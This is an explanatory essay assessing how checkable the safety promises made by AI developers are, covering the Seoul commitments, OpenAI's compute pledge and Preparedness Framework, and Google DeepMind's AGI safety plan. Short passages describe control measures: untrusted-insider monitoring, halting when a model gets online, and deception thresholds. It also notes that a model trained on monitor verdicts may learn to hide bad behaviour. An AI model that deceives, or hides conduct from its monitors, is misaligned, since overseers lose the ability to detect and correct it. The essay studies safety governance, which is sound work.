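# Vague and checkable promises in published plans for safe transformative AI

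## What makes a promise in a safety plan checkable

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and they and outside researchers have published plans for doing so safely. Most company plans use a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means general AI at roughly human level. The plans contain many promises, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities or halting work if the danger outgrows the protections. An outsider could check some of these promises, but even the company's own staff couldn't check others, because the wording doesn't specify what would count as breaking them.

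### The documents and their authors

AGI plans are the broadest documents. In an AGI plan, a developer or researcher explains to other researchers, governments and the public how people should build very capable AI. A safety framework is narrower. It is a developer's standing policy on catastrophic risk, which sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and the developer's staff are supposed to follow it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the concept to METR's own proposal in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

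Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a given action if a model reaches a given capability (a threshold). In the version of its framework that METR surveyed, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if an AI reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the danger. The action is clear, but the trigger is less so, since Meta judges both whether the AI has reached the threshold and whether mitigation is possible. Amazon's framework is vague about the action. Once evaluations show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, Amazon's developers "will apply appropriate safeguards", but an outsider who learned of the crossing still could not tell what Amazon was obliged to do. xAI wrote of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is discretionary language, meaning wording that leaves the author free not to act.

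Anthropic also publishes dated safety goals, which it says are not binding. Researchers outside the companies write checklists of what a developer should have done by the time its AI reaches given capabilities, for use by developers and anyone who wants to grade them. Companies also sign short joint pledges, which governments often broker, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

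### Promises, and sentences that look like promises

Suppose a company's safety plan discusses an outside audit of its security. "We will publish an outside audit by 1 June" is a commitment. "We aim to publish one by 1 June, and may revise this date" is a goal. "Developers should publish outside audits" is a recommendation, and doesn't commit its author to publishing one before other developers do, or if they never do. "Outside audits will probably be routine by next summer" is a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise.

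These distinctions matter for assigning blame, but they are a poor guide to which promises can be tested. Political scientists faced the same problem with election manifestos. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) counts a statement as a pledge only if it commits a party to an action or outcome that researchers can later show to have happened or not. It rejects "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as rhetoric, despite the firm wording, because no evidence could settle it. It accepts softer wording such as "we support" if the party backs the action unequivocally and the action is testable. By the same reasoning, a goal with a date in a safety plan can be easier to check than a solemn commitment.

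Different researchers apply the definition fairly consistently. Nine researchers separately marked up part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto and found 99 pledges between them, with an average agreement of 74 percent between any two. When seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges, pairs of them agreed 93 percent of the time. So deciding what counts as a pledge was harder than deciding whether it had been kept. But the 93 percent overstates how well the method would work for AI companies, because a specialist on each country had already gathered the evidence from legislation, budgets and similar records, and had given every researcher the same file. Much of the evidence on how an AI company tests or secures its models is not public.

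Thomson and colleagues applied their definition to over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, and their results contradict the common view that parties break their promises. Nobody could have defended the parties this way if their pledges had been too vague to test.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The study of international agreements, where there is often no court to appeal to, offers a second set of tools. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) rate agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how far its wording narrows the room for reasonable interpretation. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rules and settle disputes.

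Each scale can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was also binding, but most of its commitments were general and urged action rather than requiring it. The Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later.

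An agreement is less binding if it has an escape clause, a provision that releases a party in stated circumstances. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The European Convention on Human Rights also has exceptions, but a commission and a court supervised their use.

Abbott and colleagues also explain why vague wording does little harm in some places and a lot in others. American antitrust law vaguely prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade", but it works because courts have built up precedent on what the phrase means. Without such precedent, the actors a vague rule governs mostly interpret it themselves. This is largely the case with company safety frameworks, where the developer that wrote "appropriate safeguards" also decides which safeguards are appropriate.

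### Five questions

Together the two literatures suggest five questions to put to any promise in a safety plan:

1. Who acts? A named company can fail to do something. "The industry" cannot, or not in a way that anyone has to answer for.
2. What do they do? The action has to be one that evidence could show to have happened or not.
3. By what date, or on what trigger? Without one or the other, a promise is never overdue.
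4. What could an outsider see? The best answer is external verification, meaning confirmation by someone outside the developer who has seen enough evidence to disagree.
5. What follows from failure? Answers run from a legal penalty to nothing at all, and an escape clause can mean that there was no failure to begin with.

A promise is checkable if it names the actor, the action and the date or trigger, and leaves evidence that an outsider can see. A company can still break a checkable promise without facing any consequences. This reference's answers to the five questions for a particular document are interpretations, which the document's author might well dispute.

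### Two promises from Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an opening statement and eight numbered paragraphs. In the opening statement, the companies promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which was held in February 2025. In paragraph V, they promise to "continually invest in advancing their ability to implement" the previous four paragraphs, which cover assessing risks, setting thresholds and keeping risks below them.

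| | Publish a framework | Continually invest |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| What do they do? | Publish a document on severe risks | Invest, with no amount and no unit |
| By when? | The Paris summit, February 2025 | No date |
| What could an outsider see? | A public document, or none | What the company discloses, minus some commercially sensitive detail |
| What follows from failure? | No stated consequence | No stated consequence |

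After the summit, anyone could check online whether a company had kept its promise to publish. The promise to invest has no such date. A company could keep it by hiring one more safety tester in 2025 or by doubling its safety staff. Even a company that halved its safety budget could call the remaining half an investment. Checking the promise would require a baseline and a set of accounts to compare with it, and the signatories promised neither. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that goes through the paragraphs to see which companies already comply, has only the note "Too meta to evaluate" for paragraph V, the promise to invest. It has the same note for paragraph VI, in which the companies promise to adhere to paragraphs I to V.

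Parts of paragraph V come closer to being testable. The investment "should include processes to assess and monitor the adequacy of mitigations", and a reader can at least look for such a process in a published framework.

The companies also said that their approaches to the numbered paragraphs "may evolve in the future". On a natural reading, this applies to the investing but not the publishing, because the publishing deadline is outside the numbered paragraphs. The companies promised that if one of them changes its approach, it will publicly explain why, which is a fairly good if-then commitment.

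### Who published

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the summit, bringing the total to twenty. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies as yet to publish: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for on-device AI. METR includes neither among the published policies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty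 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, failed to honour the commitment.

Even this promise takes some judgement to score, because someone has to decide which frameworks count as "focused on severe risks". METR includes Cohere's document, although Cohere concentrates on matters such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. A stricter reader could have excluded it. The manifesto coders had much the same trouble, and agreed on only 74 percent of pledges.

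The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, was stricter. On 19 February 2025 it reported that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade, Anthropic's, was a B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both are on METR's list of publishers, because METR records whether a framework exists, whereas the Midas Project graded companies on the whole promise, including risk thresholds, which it found vague at every company.

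Having a deadline probably helped get frameworks published. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the existing frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. But companies were also under pressure that year from the European Union and California, which were both drawing up rules for such documents.

### Precise, binding and adequate

A signatory that published on time kept a precise promise, but that doesn't show that the promise was binding or that keeping it made anyone much safer. Abbott and colleagues treat a rule's stringency as separate from all three of their scales, and illustrate why with drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 is precise but wouldn't change how they drive, while a vague instruction to "drive slowly" would slow them to 40 if they took it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual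 speed.

The Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework required little or no change from some signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks of some sort when they signed, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* restates the duty to publish with the exception "unless they have already done so". Promises that require no change are easier to keep, as election pledges show. In the manuscript of their study, Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties at least partly fulfilled 89 percent of their pledges to leave things as they were, compared with 59 percent of their pledges overall.

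A company can also interpret a vague promise generously. Any signatory could take "continually invest" as a duty to spend a tenth of its budget on safety, and so do far more than the deadline required. But outsiders would have no grounds for complaint if it stopped.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five large developers with fuller frameworks but finds that these have "weak teeth", sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) formally scored twelve frameworks and likewise concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

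A promise can become legally binding without becoming any clearer. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which can give legal force to what began as company policy. By contrast, the White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six developers signed in September 2026, remains self-regulatory, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Abbott and colleagues treat legal obligation as different in kind from moral obligation, so a "morally binding" commitment ranks low on the obligation scale. The Joint Commitment centres on independent audits, which are at least definite events that either happen or don't.

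In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron, and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Mistral had not been among the twelve companies METR listed in December 2025 as having published safety policies. The ten Dumfries House Principles followed in early December 2026, with signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Their commitments are meant to create "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. That phrase, at least, is too vague to check, as is respect for families.

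## OpenAI's compute pledge and Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its AGI plan, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, on 24 February 2023, fifteen months before it signed the Seoul commitments. In the plan, it argued for a gradual route to AGI, in which developers release increasingly powerful systems while people and institutions adjust to each one. It has since pledged a share of its computing power to safety research and written a detailed policy on dangerous capabilities. These later promises are more precise than the plan, but OpenAI still decides most of what would count as keeping them.

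### Acts and attitudes in the 2023 plan

Much of what OpenAI wrote about its own conduct describes an attitude. It said it was "becoming increasingly cautious" and would "operate as if these risks are existential". A manifesto coder would reject both statements, because no evidence could show that the company had stopped operating with this attitude.

OpenAI thought it important that "efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", which is a recommendation for AGI developers in general rather than a commitment by OpenAI. It did promise to "talk about this in more detail later this year", and this is the plan's only deadline. OpenAI also wrote that independent review before training and limits on the growth of computing power "may be important" at some point.

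A few sentences do promise actions. OpenAI planned to run experiments that would gather outside views on how people should be allowed to use AI, and to make it easy for users to change how its products behave. It also said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but OpenAI didn't say how it would measure the balance or what it would change.

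The plan's description of the company was easier to check. OpenAI said a nonprofit governed it and that it had capped its shareholders' returns, so that it would have less reason to release something catastrophically dangerous. But these were facts about 2023, and OpenAI hadn't promised to keep them true. In October 2025 OpenAI added a note saying this account of its structure was out of date.

In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil, which promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist might ask whether there is a single, easily noticed point when that happens, and what ExxonMobil will do until then. Alexander wrote that OpenAI wasn't planning to stop doing "normal AI company stuff" now, but would do everything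 right at some indefinite point, when it decided that AI was a threat.

Alexander could see why a sincere company might wait to slow down. A developer with a two-year lead might prefer to save that time for when AI is nearly dangerous, because researchers would learn more from studying stronger systems. But this only works if the developer keeps its lead and then slows down, and he doubted both. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months.

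Alexander also questioned a clause in OpenAI's Charter that the plan refers to. In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who would judge the odds, define AGI, and decide which projects were value-aligned. He wanted "firmer trigger-action plans" to stop OpenAI from changing its criteria later. He still welcomed the statement, and set himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether it had led to anything.

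### A fifth of the compute

On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI much smarter than humans to follow human intent. Compute means computing power, which mostly comes from specialised chips. OpenAI also announced a team to work on the problem, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

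OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team never got close to the promised amount of compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. But Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and five of the sources backed up his account.

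Even if every detail is right, it's hard to say that OpenAI broke the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027. The announcement also gave no figure for the compute secured by July 2023, so an outsider couldn't work out what 20% of it was.

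The words "secured to date" fix the amount of compute pledged, so the pledge becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as its stock grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and that its stock then grew fourfold a year. The pledge would be worth 20 units. By July 2026 the stock would be 100 × 4³ = 6,400 units, and 20 units would be about 0.3% of it. A reader who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect 1,280 units, 64 times as much. Waiting would also make the pledge easier to keep, because by July 2027 the 20 units would be less than 0.1% of the stock.

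OpenAI's later restatements didn't settle the matter. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their wording left out the pledge's limit to compute that OpenAI had already secured. OpenAI restored that limit in its reply, but gave the timeframe as a "multi-year period" instead of four years and said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on 1 August 2024 that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

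The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading that the pledge covered "safety efforts across the entire company." In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI said they would contribute to superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. OpenAI's reading covers both kinds of work, so the company could keep the pledge with work it was already doing when it made the pledge.

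The announcement also set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years, though OpenAI said it might not succeed. The goal was in one respect more checkable than the compute pledge, because outsiders would have a say in whether OpenAI had met it, which they did not have for the pledge. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem includes convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it has been solved.

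### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

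The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group is to "strive" to make recommendations that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

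The chief executive, or a person they designate, then makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and can reject the group's advice or act without asking for it. OpenAI states explicitly that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster".

Only the board can override the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary", but OpenAI doesn't say when that would be. Two months earlier, in an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) had described the committee's power more definitely, as "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Neither document requires the board to step in.

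If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. This escape clause is fairly careful. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. An outsider could check at least the public acknowledgement.

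When the advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A dangerous release elsewhere could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without any formal adjustment, and so without a public acknowledgement.

The framework's firmest wording is about Critical models: OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Future of Life Institute reasonably reads the framework as a commitment to pause development or deployment if the mitigations are inadequate, but OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt. If it had a standard ready when a model crossed the threshold, this clause wouldn't require it to stop.

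OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI lists many possible safeguards and ways to test them, but warns that the list isn't a definitive checklist. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, found the new structure more sensible than the old one and liked its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI generally hadn't said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

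### Does the framework demand anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, tried to grade the framework's wording more systematically. They used the idea of affordances, meaning what an object makes possible for a particular person in particular circumstances. Their scale runs from "allows", the weakest grade, through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands", with "discourages" and "refuses" as negative grades. Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody can work around them.

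They first compared the risks that OpenAI prioritises with the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature. They then graded what individual clauses do for the chief executive, the advisory group and the board's safety committee. They don't report whether a second person, grading separately, would have reached the same results. Thomson and colleagues did check this for election pledges.

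Their first finding is that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of risks, in three of the 24 categories, and requires evaluation of none. Covering only three categories is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI limits the framework to severe harms that are sudden or irreversible and says that it handles others elsewhere. Coggins and colleagues themselves note that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and much else.

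The paper's second finding is that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. As evidence, the paper cites OpenAI's decision to drop the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. On the paper's own scale, that looks more like allowing release than encouraging it.

The third is that the framework allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if competitors do. The clauses on final decisions and residual risk support this, although OpenAI also writes that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI doesn't say which clause takes precedence if the chief executive disagrees with the advisory group. The authors add that the chief executive co-leads the board committee that is supposed to oversee him. They cite the 2024 announcement of the committee's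 founding, which can't show who led it in 2025, when they were writing.

All three findings rest on the claim that a document OpenAI can set aside demands nothing. The authors call the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file". This would be true of any voluntary policy, so it can't help compare OpenAI's framework with another company's. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the claim is about obligation and leaves out precision. By this standard, neither "halt further development" nor a clause saying that the advisory group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" counts as a demand. Yet someone who knew the facts could tell if OpenAI had broken the first, whereas OpenAI can't break the second because "may opt" permits either choice.

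Coggins and colleagues also make an exception to their rule that a PDF can't demand anything. They find that the framework refuses the advisory group any power to block the chief executive, but a refusal is as strong as a demand, so it's hard to see how a PDF could make one and not the other. A better version of their claim is that the framework's force depends on the person it applies to. The chief executive can set aside the advisory process, but the staff who run the tests and write the reports presumably can't. So the framework may well make demands of OpenAI's employees, and the finding that it makes none holds mainly for the chief executive.

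California's Senate Bill 53 may have given published frameworks some legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, but said that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A regulator could perhaps enforce only some of the promises in it.

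### The first Critical model

The halt clause had its first real test in August 2026. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that were guiding the pace of development. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to compute costs. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes monitoring, this spending might count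 towards the 2023 pledge.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and set out the required safeguards. The post still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework for the threshold's definition, so the rewrite apparently hadn't replaced that version yet. OpenAI had also promised to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, but it could review the framework without publishing anything.

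The staff who carry out the framework may have changed more than its text. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework assigns roles to the advisory group and the chief executive but doesn't require OpenAI to keep any particular team, so OpenAI could have disbanded the preparedness team without breaking a promise in the framework.

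### Which promises carry dates

OpenAI has given dates for what it expects its AI to be able to do. It estimates that AI systems will do a significant portion of its research by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

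| Published statement | Date or trigger | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a significant portion of OpenAI's research | March 2028 | Forecast |
| AI makes more significant discoveries | 2028 and beyond | Forecast |
| Solve the core challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Goal |
| Dedicate 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | July 2027 | Commitment |
| Review the Preparedness Framework | At least once a year | Commitment |
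| Halt development until a Critical standard exists | A model reaches Critical | Commitment |
| Specify that standard for AI self-improvement | No date given in the framework | Expectation |

OpenAI has good reason to use triggers instead of dates in the framework, since nobody knows when a model will become dangerous and a trigger still works if progress is faster than expected. But a trigger doesn't ensure that the safeguards are ready when a model reaches it. For AI self-improvement, the Critical threshold is fully automated AI research and development. One sign would be AI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI's forecast for March 2028 is right, the company could be close to that threshold by then. The framework instructs OpenAI to halt at that point until there is a standard, but it sets no date for writing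 one.

### Using discretion cautiously

A chief executive who can overrule the safety advisers can also hold back a model that the rules allow. OpenAI can also disclose more than the framework requires. It promises there to publish test results only for major deployments, but it warned the public about Astra before releasing the model, and within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities.

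This is some evidence against the view that OpenAI uses its discretion only to ship products, though issuing a warning is a smaller sacrifice than holding a model back. The framework sets no clear threshold for passing alignment tests. Its standard is "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception, and OpenAI judges for itself whether a model meets it. If OpenAI held back a model over such tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework had required this or the company's leaders had chosen to. If it released the model, they might never learn that it had failed a test.

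In November, OpenAI described its safeguards in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk*, in places very precisely. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. An engineer inside OpenAI could test the 35-second figure, but other people have to rely on OpenAI or on the outside assessors it began to admit that month, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

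### The five questions

The table applies the five questions to the compute pledge and to the April 2025 framework's promises to halt at Critical capability and to publish test results.

| | 20% of compute | Halt at Critical | Publish test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | OpenAI | OpenAI, with the chief executive making final decisions | OpenAI |
| What do they do? | Dedicate an undisclosed amount of compute to superintelligence alignment, or to safety in general | Stop development until OpenAI has specified a standard | Release the scope of testing, the evaluations and the reasons for deployment |
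| By when? | July 2027 | When OpenAI finds that a model has reached the threshold | With each major deployment |
| What could an outsider see? | Press reports and OpenAI's own statements | Whatever OpenAI announces about the threshold and the halt | The published results, with possible redactions |
| What follows from failure? | No stated consequence | Internal "corrective action", a possible reversal by the board, and perhaps legal penalties | The same, except that outsiders would notice sooner |

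The promise to publish is the least dramatic of the three and the only one that is clearly checkable, though OpenAI decides which deployments are "major". The promise to halt would have been easier to check if OpenAI had also promised to announce when a halt began and ended. To make the compute pledge checkable, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023 and how much of that it has since given to superintelligence alignment. It has until July 2027 to do so.

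## Google DeepMind's technical AGI plan and safety thresholds

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its AGI plan in April 2025, two years after OpenAI published its own. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), is much longer and more technical than OpenAI's. In more than a hundred pages, it explains how a developer could stop people from misusing AGI and stop AGI from working against its developer. But Shah, Irpan and colleagues present it as a research agenda, which commits Google to little. Google's promises about dangerous models are mostly in a much shorter document, the Frontier Safety Framework.

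### What the paper covers and assumes

The paper is about severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. It discusses four sources of such harm. In misuse, a person tells an AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. An AI can also do harm by mistake. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. Shah and colleagues address only misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and think structural risks often require new norms or institutions.

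Google DeepMind also sets aside superintelligence and plans for AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It doesn't specify exactly how much harm counts as severe. It includes the permanent destruction of humanity, excludes a self-driving car crash, and leaves society to decide the cases in between.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" states its assumptions openly. It assumes that no fundamental obstacle will keep AI at human level, and describes it as plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. AI that automates research could then speed up its own development. But the paper also assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power grow fairly gradually.

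Because Google DeepMind thinks AGI may come soon, it favours "anytime" methods, which developers can quickly add to their existing ways of training models. Because it doesn't expect big jumps, it plans for the next several increases in scale and leaves still more powerful AI for later. If a big jump came anyway, the plan could fail badly, but Google wouldn't have broken a promise, because the assumption of no big jumps is a forecast.

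The plan for preventing misuse is to test whether a model has dangerous abilities, add safeguards if it does, and then try to break the safeguards. Misalignment is harder to address because people may not be able to tell whether a more capable AI's work is any good. One proposed remedy is to have two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. In case training fails anyway, the plan also calls for developers to treat the model as an untrusted insider. They would restrict what it can access and have a monitor that uses little compute check its output, with suspicious cases going to a more capable monitor that uses more.

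Other researchers can test or dispute ideas this specific, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's talk of "becoming increasingly cautious". But the paper describes its approach as exploratory and "a roadmap rather than a solution".

### Could Google break any of it?

Shah and colleagues come closest to a commitment when they describe what Google already does. They write that, under its framework, Google evaluates whether a model can cause harm, "and puts in place security and deployment mitigations if so". This statement would be false if Google released a model that it knew could help terrorists build a biological weapon and added no safeguards. In less extreme cases, whether it was false would depend on how the framework defines a dangerous ability and an adequate safeguard.

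Google DeepMind writes that once safeguards are in place, "our approach dictates creating a detailed argument" that they reduce the risk of misuse enough. "Dictates" is a strong word. A Google employee could check whether this argument existed for a particular model, but an outsider could do so only if Google published it.

Google DeepMind also warns against training a model on the verdicts of the system that monitors it, since the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The advice is useful and specific, but the wording is only "we may want to avoid" this, so Google would not break a promise by doing it. If the wording were "we will avoid", an auditor with access to Google's training records could check whether Google had complied.

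Google DeepMind says it also "invest[s] in" research that supports the other defences, such as interpretability, the study of how models work internally. This is too vague to check, like the Seoul promise to "continually invest".

Some of the plan's hedging is honest. Google DeepMind says that interpretability isn't yet good enough for the uses it hopes for, so a promise to rely on it would have been reckless. Scientific uncertainty is a weaker reason to hedge about keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training. Google DeepMind could do that without a scientific breakthrough, though later research could show that training on the verdicts is safe.

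### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Google first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times. Version 3.1 (Google, 2026) dates from 17 April 2026 and was still the latest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

The main thresholds are "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if it had no safeguards. Version 3.1 has five. Three concern misuse, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, and two concern AI research and development (R&D).

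Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, but it may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google will assess how close the model is to the critical level, involve experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. "Most" plans will centre on measures to stop people from stealing or misusing the model. But if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold.

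Google's firmest rule is that a model that has reached a critical level can be released only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". This requires a decision, but Google doesn't say who makes it and gives no numerical threshold for "acceptable". The earlier version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) did name three internal councils that might review response plans.

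Google also recommends a security level for each threshold, on a scale from the research institute RAND. Google can use a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because that security matches what other developers apply to similar models, so a rival's weak security could justify weak security at Google.

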